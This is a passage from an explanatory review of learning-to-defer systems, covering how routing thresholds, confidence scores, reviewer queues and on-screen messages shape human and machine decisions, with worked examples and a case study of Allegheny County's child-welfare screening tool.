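The machine's error rate has fallen by a quarter, but the gap between the groups has grown from 15 points to almost 19, which an owner who looked only at the last column would miss. The confidence score picks out most of the machine's errors about city claimants but is useless for villagers, whose deferred cases contain errors at the same rate as the ones the machine keeps. An owner who knew only that the router defers 20% of cases and that the machine gets 9.4% of the rest wrong could not tell this router from one that treats the two groups the other way round.

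According to Leitão and colleagues, Jones and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that systems which decline to answer when unsure can worsen existing biases if nobody designs them with fairness in mind. Those systems learned nothing about a human reviewer, so one could hope that learning to defer would do better.

The results in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) give reason to doubt that the people who set a router can know what it will do. The researchers tested a plain confidence rule, a method that compares the machine's confidence with a model of human error, and the 2023 loss function of Mozannar and colleagues. In a set of chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When each router was set to defer about 10% of all images, the three methods deferred 48.3%, 46% and 38.1% of that class. A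 hospital might well want this if the rare images matter most, but an owner who asked for 10% would not know it was happening unless she counted the deferrals in each class separately.

Pesenti and colleagues also removed training examples of one class from other datasets and retrained the systems. In galaxy images, that class's share of the deferred images rose from 51.3% to 89.7% under the 2023 loss, but only from 45.9% to 67.4% under the method that compares confidence. The same missing training examples can therefore produce quite different queues, depending on the method the developer picked.

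### A lopsided queue and the person who works through it

A lopsided queue is harder to plan for if it changes how accurate reviewers are. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether it does by recruiting 300 people online and keeping the 226 who left the browser tab no more than once. Each participant classified 150 images of galaxies, all deferred by a router, as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each kind, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Participants were not told during the task whether their answers were right.

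The mix of images had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but it clearly affected which images people got wrong. They did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common in their queue. Participants correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half the images, and 62% when nearly all the images were smooth, although the difference between 79% and 72% was not statistically significant. Pesenti and colleagues found the same pattern for non-smooth galaxies.

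Research on airport screening would suggest the opposite, because people there tend to miss rare items. An exploratory analysis points to a different explanation. Participants with lopsided queues were more often wrong when they switched after a long run of identical answers, rather like students who distrust an exam in which the answer is "C" five times in a row. Pesenti and colleagues don't regard the explanation as settled.

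The reviewers were paid volunteers classifying galaxies, so the results may not carry over to radiologists, and the researchers chose the 90% figure themselves. They suggest that warning reviewers about the uneven mix might help, but they didn't test this. Still, the effect is large enough to matter to an owner. If she had measured her reviewers on a balanced sample, she would expect 28 errors per hundred smooth galaxies, or 252 errors on the 900 smooth galaxies among 1,000 deferred images. She would actually get about 342. The formulas for learning to defer assume that a reviewer's accuracy on a case depends only on the reviewer and the case, but here it also depends on the other cases in the queue, which the router determines.

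### The same threshold on different cases

When an owner picks a threshold using validation cases, she gets the coverage she wants only as long as new cases resemble those cases and the scores keep the same meaning.

The merchant in this invented example has 10,000 purchases a day and a threshold of 0.95. Of these purchases, 9,000 are of familiar kinds, and 5% of them score below the threshold. The other 1,000 are unfamiliar, and 25% of them score below it. That makes 450 + 250 = 700 deferrals. The machine is wrong on 2% of the familiar purchases it keeps and 4% of the unfamiliar ones it keeps.

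Then the merchant starts selling in another country, and 3,000 of the 10,000 purchases are unfamiliar. If the scores remain calibrated, the analysts' queue grows by more than half. But suppose the machine is overconfident about the unfamiliar purchases, so that only 5% of them score below 0.95, and its scores for them are no higher when it is right than when it is wrong. It is wrong on 8% of unfamiliar purchases overall, so it is also wrong on 8% of the ones it keeps.

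| | Purchases deferred | Coverage | Errors on purchases the machine keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 700 | 93% | 201 |
| More unfamiliar purchases, calibrated scores | 1,100 | 89% | 223 |
| More unfamiliar purchases, overconfident scores | 500 | 95% | 361 |

In the second row, somebody will notice the problem because the analysts can't keep up. The third row is worse, but it looks better because coverage has gone up and the queue is shorter. A manager who watches only those figures may conclude that the business has become easier to run, even though errors have risen by 80%.

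If the scores have gone wrong, the obvious remedy is to set a new threshold using recent cases. Whether this works depends on what the score measures, according to Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*. A higher threshold ought to make the machine more accurate on the cases it keeps. Doku proves that it never makes it less accurate if, and only if, no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. Writing $c$ for the confidence score, the condition is

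$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid a\le c<b)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{right}\mid c\ge b)\quad\text{for all } a<b.$$

An owner can easily test this condition by sorting old cases into confidence bands and counting the errors in each. Doku admits that the condition amounts to requiring that confidence track accuracy, and focuses more on when it fails. Doku proposes that confidence is a good guide when the uncertainty comes from too little data, but a poor one when circumstances have changed.

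The main evidence comes from a system that predicts film ratings. Doku measured confidence by how many ratings the system already had for the user or the film. When the test users were new, leaving out the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the root-mean-square error, measured on the rating scale, from 1.057 to 1.012. When the test ratings came from a later period, leaving out the least confident 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than predicting every rating. Doku attributes this to the confidence measure being high for people with long histories even when their tastes had changed.

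Resetting the threshold on recent ratings didn't help. With 15% left out, the average error was 1.032 with the updated thresholds and 1.028 with the old ones. A different score, which measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five models Doku trained separately, brought the error down from 1.024 to 1.001 when the least certain quarter was left out. For the merchant with overconfident scores, this suggests replacing the score before moving the threshold.

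The differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from one split of one film dataset, with no person taking over the omitted cases. The favourable evidence is broader and includes an experiment on 10,000 hospital stays, in which a model assigned patients to care pathways. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increased accuracy from 86% to 93% but reduced the share of patients the model kept from 8% to 3%. A hospital that used the higher threshold could expect about 21 mistakes among the roughly 300 patients the model kept, but could not use the score to identify which patients those were.

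### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Once a router is running, its owner can measure the effect of deferring cases to people instead of predicting it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a causal question, like those researchers ask about a new drug. The question is how the outcomes of cases sent to a person differ from what they would have been otherwise.

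The comparison is easy when the owner can run the machine on deferred cases as well. A platform that moderates hate speech can do so. For each deferred post $i$, the effect of deferral on accuracy is

$$\tau_i=\mathbb{1}[\text{reviewer right}]-\mathbb{1}[\text{machine right}],$$

which is 1 if the reviewer corrected the machine, −1 if she overrode a right answer, and 0 if it made no difference. Once somebody has established the right answer, the owner knows what deferral did to that individual post. But she learns this only afterwards, and never for the posts that the machine kept, because no reviewer has given an opinion on them.

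When the machine's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because a company won't disclose them to an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just below a cut-off with cases just above it. Two purchases that score 0.949 and 0.951 are probably much alike except for who or what decides them, so if accuracy jumps at the threshold, deferral is the likely cause.

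Suppose analysts are right about 376 of 400 purchases that score just below 0.95, or 94%, and the machine is right about 364 of 400 that score just above it, or 91%. (The full method estimates the trend on each side and compares the two at the threshold.) Deferral seems to add three points of accuracy there, which would be a reason to raise the threshold if reviews are cheap enough. With so few purchases, though, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, so there might be no benefit. With 4,000 purchases on each side, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

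The estimate is an average over people near the threshold. The merchant can't use it to judge purchases that score 0.70 or 0.99, or to tell whether a particular customer at 0.949 was better off with an analyst. The merchant also needs the right answers on both sides of the threshold, so the problem of declined purchases applies here too.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. Fraudsters who discovered the threshold could break that assumption by shaping their purchases to score just above it. The machine would then look worse there than it is on ordinary customers.

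Palomba and colleagues also make the standard assumption that what happens to one case does not depend on where the router sends the others. The galaxy study casts doubt on this. If reviewers' accuracy depends on the mix of cases in their queue, the comparison measures the benefit of deferral only for the present queue, and moving the threshold changes that queue. An owner can probably rely on the estimate for a small adjustment but would need to measure again after a large one.

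### Facts that only the expert saw

The hidden facts that make human review valuable also make past decisions hard to learn from. Suppose hospital records show that patients who had an operation did worse than similar patients who took tablets. The doctors may have operated on people who looked frail, without anyone recording frailty. If so, nobody can use the records to separate the effect of the operation from the effect of frailty. Statisticians call an unrecorded factor like frailty a hidden confounder.

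Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, propose deferring when hidden facts could change which treatment is better. The developer assumes a limit, $\Lambda$, on how strongly those facts influenced the experts' choices, and the method doesn't try to guess the facts themselves. If half of the patients with certain recorded characteristics had the operation, the odds were one to one. Setting $\Lambda = 2$ means assuming that hidden facts at most doubled or halved those odds, so any such patient's chance of an operation was between one third and two thirds.

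From this assumption and the records, the method calculates a range for the average result of each treatment among patients who look alike on paper. Li and colleagues give an example with a range of 5 to 15 for one treatment and 8 to 18 for the other, where higher is better. The training target for deferral is the length of the overlap divided by the length of the two ranges together:

$$\frac{|I_0\cap I_1|}{|I_0\cup I_1|}=\frac{15-8}{18-5}=\frac{7}{13}\approx 0.54.$$

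The targets for the two treatments are 0.39 and 0.61, and the final rule picks the option with the highest of the three numbers. A model that reproduced these targets exactly would choose the second treatment without asking anyone, even though the ranges overlap for more than half their length.

The method performed well in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, and its results changed little when Li and colleagues assumed the wrong value of $\Lambda$. In the partly synthetic tests, it deferred less than a third as often as an earlier method designed for the same problem and got better results. They could raise its deferral rate by increasing a weight in the training loss, with little effect on the results. An owner who chooses between these methods, or sets that weight, is also choosing how many patients a doctor will see, possibly without realising it.

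Li and colleagues assume that the expert who receives deferred cases also made the decisions in the records, which a hospital with changing staff can't guarantee. No amount of data from the records can establish $\Lambda$ either, because $\Lambda$ describes the influence of facts that aren't in them. If the assumption is sound, the owner knows how badly hidden facts could mislead her about patients with given characteristics, but not whether the patient who has just arrived is frail. The router treats uncertainty the same way for two patients with identical records, so it will send both to a doctor or neither, whatever a doctor would notice about one of them.

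### Setting limits on the whole system

An owner who can't foresee everything a router will do may still be able to rule out some results in advance. Charusaie and Samadi give a method that adjusts a decision rule until it meets several limits. They show that the limits have to apply to the machine, router and reviewers together, because a deferral system can be unfair even if the machine and the reviewers are each fair on their own.

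Suppose the machine and the reviewers would each approve 50 of 100 city claimants and 50 of 100 villagers if they decided every case. The router defers 20 claimants from each group to the reviewers. In the city, those 20 happen to be people the machine would refuse, and the reviewers approve 15 of them. In the villages, they are people the machine would approve, and the reviewers approve only 5.

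| | Approved by the machine (80 kept) | Approved by reviewers (20 deferred) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Villages | 30 | 5 | 35 |

Separate audits of the machine and the reviewers, each covering all 200 claimants, would find nothing wrong. The 30-point gap comes entirely from how the router divided the claimants between them.

Charusaie and Samadi's method lets an owner cap a gap of this kind. The owner can also cap the difference in approval rates among people who deserve approval, or the error rate on one type of case. They tested the method on 7,214 criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. People had assessed only 1,000 of the cases. The method produced smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, but it was not necessarily more accurate when large differences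 were allowed. In a second test, on income predictions from 1.6 million census survey records, the system stayed within its limits on new data. That dataset contained no human decisions to learn from, so Charusaie and Samadi simulated an expert whose predictions were right for 85% of white people and 60% of others.

They also prove that a limit which holds on the data used for tuning will nearly hold on new data. The amount by which new data may exceed the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, so it may not hold for the merchant who has just started selling abroad. It also covers only one limit at a time, so an owner who imposes both a budget for reviews and a cap on group differences has to rely on tests for the combination.

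Such a limit lets the owner foresee results for groups, as a parliament might. She can promise that approval rates for villagers and city claimants will differ by no more than five percentage points, and with enough data and a stable population she can probably keep the promise. The limit is less useful to a villager who asks whether a person will look at her claim. The owner could run the router on her file and tell her where it would go, unless the case falls exactly on a threshold, where the method may choose at random. If the claim would stay with the machine, the owner still couldn't tell her whether a reviewer would have decided differently.

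## Does the person who receives a deferred case still decide it?

If the villager's claim goes to a reviewer, the reviewer reads the file and approves or refuses it, and nobody overrules her. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has real authority over the claim because she knows facts about it that the router's owner doesn't. But the owner has usually chosen what her screen shows about the machine, which other files are in her queue, and how long she can spend on each. If changing any of these would change her answer to the same claim, the owner has some control over deferred cases too.

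Influencing a reviewer doesn't by itself take the decision away from her. A judge influenced by a clever barrister still decides the case, partly because she knows what the barrister is trying to do and can allow for it. But a reviewer may not know that the wording of a message affects her answers.

### What the screen says about the machine

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of such messages with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. A router had deferred all 80, and the researchers chose them so that the machine was right on half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the machine had deferred, 20 with the machine's prediction, and 20 with both.

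With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note about deferral raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing people the prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The loss came from the photographs that the machine got wrong. On those, the prediction alone made people 8.7 percentage points less accurate than no message did, while on the photographs that the machine got right it made them only 5.1 points more accurate. People and the machine tended to find the same photographs difficult, so a wrong prediction often reached someone who was already unsure, and unsure people followed the machine more. (This isn't inevitable. Bondi and colleagues cite a study in which call screeners at a child-welfare hotline caught many of a risk model's mistakes.)

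In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) give owners a reason to be careful about announcing a deferral while hiding the prediction. They asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

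The table covers only the conditions with predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians who saw the message missed 11 more than clinicians working without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that the machine "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians still took a withheld prediction to mean the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. In an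 exploratory analysis, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age and training.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, and the researchers found an issue with the survey's selection procedure after they had collected the data. The result still matters for anyone who trains a router on old records. Suppose clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments in the records, and the machine would miss 36%. A router trained to reduce missed treatments will defer to the clinicians, but if the message raises their rate to 42%, patients will do worse than if the machine had decided. The clinicians still choose every treatment, but whoever wrote the message has changed how many patients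 go untreated.

### Cases that suit people

A router can also make reviewers more accurate without changing their judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. The router estimated how likely people were to recognise each photograph and deferred those it predicted they would classify more accurately than the machine. One group received deferred photographs and knew they were deferred, a second received deferred photographs without knowing, and a third received a random selection.

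The groups were right 84.5%, 83.7% and 67.1% of the time. The machine alone would have got 60% of the deferred photographs right. Together, people and machine reached 80%, against 75.8% for the machine alone. These figures imply that the router deferred about 17% of the photographs. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, likewise found that joint performance improved when an AI delegated work to people, but not when people chose what to delegate to the AI.

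The first two groups in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment did well because the router had picked photographs that people find easy, not because anyone had become better at recognising photographs. Knowing about the deferral made no significant difference, unlike in the Serengeti and hospital experiments, so an owner cannot know whether a message about deferral will help, harm or do nothing until she has tried it on her own reviewers.

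People who worked on deferred photographs were also more satisfied, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale against 3.35 for the third group. Their greater confidence in their ability statistically accounted for the difference. But the task took ten minutes, and one of the three satisfaction questions was about people's own performance. The result therefore shows that people like work they are good at, but not that they like having a machine allocate it.

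A router that relies on the machine's confidence may have the opposite effect. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the Serengeti photographs correctly, but Bondi and colleagues' participants labelled only about 60% of a selection of deferred ones correctly. Clinicians in the hospital experiment rated cases as slightly harder when the machine deferred. Neither finding directly contradicts Hemmer and colleagues' result, but people seem unlikely to feel competent if they spend a day on photographs they get wrong about 40% of the time.

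Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, worry that AI will take over enjoyable tasks and leave people to check its output. They asked 800 people to play managers who assign projects to a human or an AI, but didn't measure reviewers' satisfaction. In the first study, with 200 participants, it took about 35 points of the worker's enjoyment, on a scale that went up to 100, to offset a 10-point difference in accuracy. When the other 600 were also told the stakes of each project, it took about 30 points for low-stakes projects and 61 for high-stakes ones. The standard formulas for learning to defer give enjoyment no weight, so an owner who cares about it has to add it to the formula herself.

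### How often reviewers meet what they are looking for

In the chest X-ray tests by Pesenti and colleagues, one router deferred 10% of all images but 48.3% of those showing a collapsed lung. If about 3.2% of new images show a collapsed lung, as in the training data, then roughly 15% of the images that router defers would show one.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell a signal from noise, explains why this could matter. Suppose that a radiologist's impression of each image is a number. For healthy lungs it averages 0, for collapsed lungs it averages 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. She reports a collapse when the number exceeds a cut-off $c$. If $\pi$ is the share of collapsed lungs in her queue and both kinds of error are equally bad, she makes the fewest errors with

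$$c = 1+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

| Share of collapsed lungs in the queue | Best cut-off | Collapsed lungs found | Healthy lungs reported as collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.74 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 1.87 | 55% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

The radiologist is equally good at telling collapsed lungs from healthy ones in every row, but when collapses are rare she needs stronger evidence before she reports one. A cautious hospital might defer many more images, most of them healthy, so that the share showing a collapse falls from 15% to 3%. She would then find 23 of every 100 collapsed lungs that were already in the queue, instead of 55. Treating a missed collapse as ten times as bad as a false alarm lowers all the cut-offs, but she would still find only 66% of collapses when the share is 3%, compared with 90% when it is 15%.

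Airport screeners tend to miss rare items, which fits this account, but the galaxy volunteers in Pesenti and colleagues' study erred in the opposite direction. The theory assumes that reviewers know or learn the mix of cases, whereas the volunteers got no feedback. An owner should therefore expect the mix to affect which errors reviewers make, but can't predict the direction from theory alone.

### A hundred cases and time for eighty

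Suppose a router defers 100 cases a day to a team that can handle 80. Someone has to set a rule for the other 20, and that rule may have received less attention than the threshold.

- The cases can wait. After 50 working days the backlog is 1,000 cases, or twelve and a half days' work.
- The machine's answers can stand. If the machine is wrong on 30% of deferred cases and reviewers on 12%, that means six errors a day among the 20 where reviewers would have made two or three.
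- The system can refuse all 20. If 15 of the applicants deserve approval, it refuses 15 people wrongly every day.
- Reviewers can speed up, from a little over five minutes a case to about four, which takes them closer to the nominal review that Green criticises.

Under the second and third rules, if any person decides the 20 cases, it is whoever wrote the rule. Waiting postpones the decisions. The last rule leaves the 20 cases to the reviewers but may make all 100 decisions worse. The order of the queue also matters, since the 20 could be the last to arrive or the ones where the machine's uncertainty is lowest.

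Letting the machine's answers stand on deferred cases is the easiest rule to program, but it uses the machine where it is weakest. The Serengeti model was right about 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) trains the predictor and router separately to avoid making the predictor even worse on deferred cases. Its method estimates each analyst's chance of error on each case, then searches for the assignment with the lowest total cost that respects everyone's workload limit. When somebody is away, the owner can change the limits without retraining anything. With simulated teams of nine fraud analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

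Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, go further and make the threshold depend on the queue. In their model, a language model answers each question and reports a confidence level, for example by answering 20 times and counting how often it agrees with itself. The system then compares two costs. Releasing the answer costs $c_e(1-h)$ on average, where $c_e$ is the cost of an error and $h$ is the model's accuracy at that confidence level. Deferring costs $M(b)$, where $b$ is the number of questions already waiting. It includes the expert's time and the expected cost of making later questions wait. The system defers when

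$$h < 1-\frac{M(b)}{c_e}.$$

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, and deferral carries a penalty of 0.3 when the queue is empty and 0.5 when four questions are waiting. The system then defers a question if the model's chance of answering correctly is below 70% in the first case or 50% in the second. A question that the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly goes to an expert if the queue is empty, but gets the model's answer if four questions are waiting. When the queue is full, the system releases the model's answer however doubtful it is.

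A deferral rule that ignores the queue doesn't protect human judgment. When the experts were slow in Saketos and colleagues' simulations, two such methods kept the queue full between 41% and 56% of the time. Every question that arrived while it was full went to the model, including those that most needed an expert. A threshold that falls as the queue grows at least saves the remaining places for those questions.

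The owner of such a system sets a penalty for waiting instead of a single threshold. In one set of simulations, raising that penalty from 0.005 to 0.5 per question reduced the share of deferred questions from 49.6% to 22.9%, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.1%. A manager who thinks she is setting a target for waiting times could make this change without realising that it takes away more than half of the experts' cases. The simulated experts are always right, so the model leaves out any effect of hurry on their judgment.

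### What reviewers can't learn from their queue

Reviewers can notice only one kind of routing mistake. If the router keeps deferring easy cases, they will see them and complain, but they never see the cases it should have deferred and didn't. When the merchant's scores became overconfident, the analysts' queue got shorter, and none of the machine's extra errors reached them.

Experience with deferred cases can also mislead reviewers about the machine. Someone who judged the Serengeti model by her queue would think it little better than chance, although it was right about nearly all the photographs she never saw. Another reviewer might agree with the machine on most deferred cases and conclude that the router defers too many. Because she sees only deferred cases, nothing in her queue could show her that it should defer more. Over the years this could shift a threshold toward fewer deferrals,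 though none of the experiments above lasted long enough to show it.

Saketos and colleagues show the same problem in an algorithm. One version of their system estimates the model's accuracy at each confidence level from the questions that experts have answered. If the model does well on the first few questions at some level, the system stops deferring questions at that level. It then gets no more expert answers about them, so it can't correct its estimate if the early results were luck. On one set of mathematics problems, the extra cost of such mistakes ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs.

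Their remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. In a run of 100,000 questions, the method treats ten right answers out of ten as evidence of only about 25% accuracy, and 100 out of 100 as evidence of about 87%. If the threshold is 0.7, the model needs about 40 right answers in a row before the system relies on it. This stops the system from relying on the model too early, but the method assumes that the model's accuracy never changes. If the model gets worse after the system has begun to rely on it, experts may no longer receive the questions that would reveal the decline.

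People also need to see some of the cases the machine keeps, for the same reason. If the merchant's analysts checked 50 of those purchases a day, chosen at random, they would find about 22 errors in 20 days at the launch error rate and 38 once the scores were overconfident, enough to show that something had changed. Customers who ask for a person to review the machine's decision can reveal other errors, but only those that somebody notices and reports. The random purchases should probably go in a separate queue. Mixing them with the deferred ones would make fraud rarer in the analysts' work, and if signal detection theory describes the analysts correctly, they would then miss more of it.

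### Letting a person decide every case

Under deferral, either the person or the machine decides each case alone, so what the other could contribute can go unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two yes-or-no facts about a patient. The machine has one, perhaps from vital signs, and the doctor learns the other by talking to the patient. Each of the four combinations calls for a different diagnosis. Either fact alone rules out two diagnoses but leaves a guess between the other two, so the machine and the doctor are each right half the time. A router that has only the machine's fact can't improve on that by choosing between them, whereas anyone with both facts would always be right.

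Pugnana and colleagues therefore let the machine ask the expert for information and then make the final prediction. Here too, a limit on how often it may ask produces a threshold. This arrangement may improve accuracy, but the doctor only supplies information and no longer decides even the cases that reach her. If control requires a person to judge each case, this is a step backwards.

Giacchetta and colleagues keep the person in charge. Somebody decides every case, and a learned policy chooses when to show her extra information, such as the machine's prediction. Let $r_0(x)$ be the average person's expected loss on case $x$ without the information and $r_1(x)$ the expected loss with it. The value of showing it is

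$$V(x)=r_0(x)-r_1(x).$$

If the budget allows disclosure in 20% of cases, the policy shows the information in the 20% with the highest values, except where showing it would do harm. To estimate the two losses, the developer needs decisions from at least two people on each training case, one made with the information and one without.

In the Serengeti results, showing people the machine's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the machine was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If the machine is right half the time, showing the prediction lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on average. If those two effects stayed the same, showing it would raise average accuracy only when the machine was right more than 63% of the time.

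The owner has less power over outcomes when people review every case. When a router leaves a case with the machine, the machine's answer takes effect. But in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, showing people the machine's answer raised their agreement with it by only about 8 percentage points. Reviewers who see every case can also notice the claimant in intensive care and see what happens when the machine gives no answer. However, they have to do the work that deferral was supposed to save.

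Whoever chooses what reviewers see can still influence their decisions. The policy in Giacchetta and colleagues' experiments is designed to reduce all errors, but the same mathematics works with other losses. A merchant who counted only missed frauds could show analysts a fraud score whenever it was likely to make them decline a purchase. Each analyst would still decide every purchase on her screen, but she wouldn't know that the merchant had shown her the score for that reason. The most direct protection is to let her see the score whenever she asks for it. In Giacchetta and colleagues' two user studies, the learned policy did better than people's own choices about when to see information on some comparisons and no better on others, so letting reviewers ask may reduce accuracy in some jobs.

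## Who has set the thresholds in systems in use

When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be neglected, a call screener and her supervisor always decide whether to send an investigator to the family. The county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 before they decide. It calculates the score from county records about the people named in the call, including child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records.

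This is triage rather than deferral, because the machine never settles a call by itself. The threshold changes how closely people look at a case, or how hard it is for them to choose one of the answers. How much an owner can influence decisions by moving the threshold therefore depends on how often people go along with the machine.

### Why the county chose 18

The tool ranks children by the estimated probability that a judge will order their removal from home within two years. Each point on the scale covers about 5% of the children's records in the developers' data, so a child who scores 20 is among the 5% with the highest estimated risk. The county chose 18 as the score above which screeners must send an investigator unless a supervisor overrules the requirement. The developers left that choice to the county in their first report, published by the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny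 County DHS, 2019).

According to the same report, the aim was to include as many as possible of the children involved in a death or near-death from abuse, because the county's leaders gave those cases the highest priority. The flag covered 60 of 123 such cases (49%) and 24% of all referrals, the county's word for reports to the hotline.

That aim alone cannot have produced the threshold of 18, because a threshold of 17 would catch at least as many of these children and a threshold of 1 would catch them all. Somebody also had to judge how many families the county could or should investigate. In reporting the 49%, the developers used these cases as a proxy for high-risk families and did not claim that the flag would have saved the children. The death or injury came more than 50 days after the call in only 18 referrals, and the developers treat a gap that long as the minimum for calling it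 preventable in any way.

The threshold also covers more families than its definition suggests. Scores of 18, 19 and 20 together account for about 15% of children's records, but one child with such a score is enough to flag a whole household. If siblings' scores were independent, the share of households with $n$ children that the county flagged would be

$$1-0.85^n,$$

or 15% of households with one child, 28% with two and 39% with three. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real increase must be smaller, but the rule probably explains most of the difference between 15% and 24%.

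### What the flag changed

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared calls from before the county had any tool with calls from late October 2019 onwards. By then the county had replaced its first model and renamed the flag the "high-risk protocol". It had also added a "low-risk protocol", which makes dismissal the default for some low-scoring calls. The table shows how often screeners chose an investigation when the law left them free to choose. (Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse.)

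| Risk group | Investigated before any tool | Investigated with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% |
| Low | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | 47% | 40% |
| High | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% |

Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated the "high" group, whose members mostly score just below the threshold, about as often as the group above the threshold. Afterwards, the rate barely changed in the "high" group and rose by 31 percentage points in the group above the threshold. When Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for differences between the families and for some other changes, the rise was 21 percentage points, and there was no statistically significant change in the "high" group.

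If screeners had simply been learning from the score, we would expect at least some increase among children who scored 16 or 17. There was none, which suggests that the flag and its default answer changed more decisions than the score did. Screeners may also just have taken the strongest warnings most seriously. A better test of the threshold's effect would compare calls that scored 17 with calls that scored 18, as Palomba and colleagues do with cases on either side of a threshold.

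More investigations of flagged families can mean fewer for others. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the share of calls leading to an investigation stayed at about 45% after the tool was introduced, probably because the county investigates as many families as its resources allow. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among calls that qualified for the flag and fell among low- and moderate-risk calls. The county's leaders had therefore changed which families were visited without much changing the number of visits.

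It is harder to say whether the right families were investigated. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that investigations of flagged families led to services, such as continuing support from the county, less often than before (39% against 48%, after adjustment). But this share also fell for abuse reports, where the score plays no part in the decision to investigate, so the drop doesn't show that the tool flagged the wrong families. They conclude that the tool and the policies around it modestly improved a range of outcomes, but they cannot separate the effects of the two, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the later period.

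### Overruling the flag

Supervisors can overrule a flag, and often do. In a note to its *Impact Evaluation Summary*, Allegheny County DHS (2019) reports that staff followed only 61% of flags between December 2016 and November 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the next version, which selects investigation by default and requires a supervisor who disagrees to justify the decision in writing. From late 2019 onwards, staff followed 82% of flags.

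The threshold stayed at 18 while its influence on people's decisions grew. Some of the increase may have come from the extra effort of writing a justification. But the developers had also changed the model to account for the caller's allegations, which screeners had always relied on heavily, so supervisors may have agreed with it more often because it was better.

In the remaining 18%, or 928 occasions, a flagged child's case was dismissed. Judges removed 2.8% of these children from home within 180 days, compared with 9.3% of the flagged children whose families the county investigated. The difference is consistent with supervisors having information that the model lacked, but it does not prove this, because an investigation makes it more likely that someone will find grounds for removal.

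Other caseworkers seem to pay still less attention to scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they used the scores. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on history or on particular risk factors and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score, although they did not object to such tools on principle. The same triage system could therefore control most decisions in one office and very few in another, so an owner who wants to know how much her threshold affects decisions has to measure what people do with it.

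### Moving the low-risk threshold
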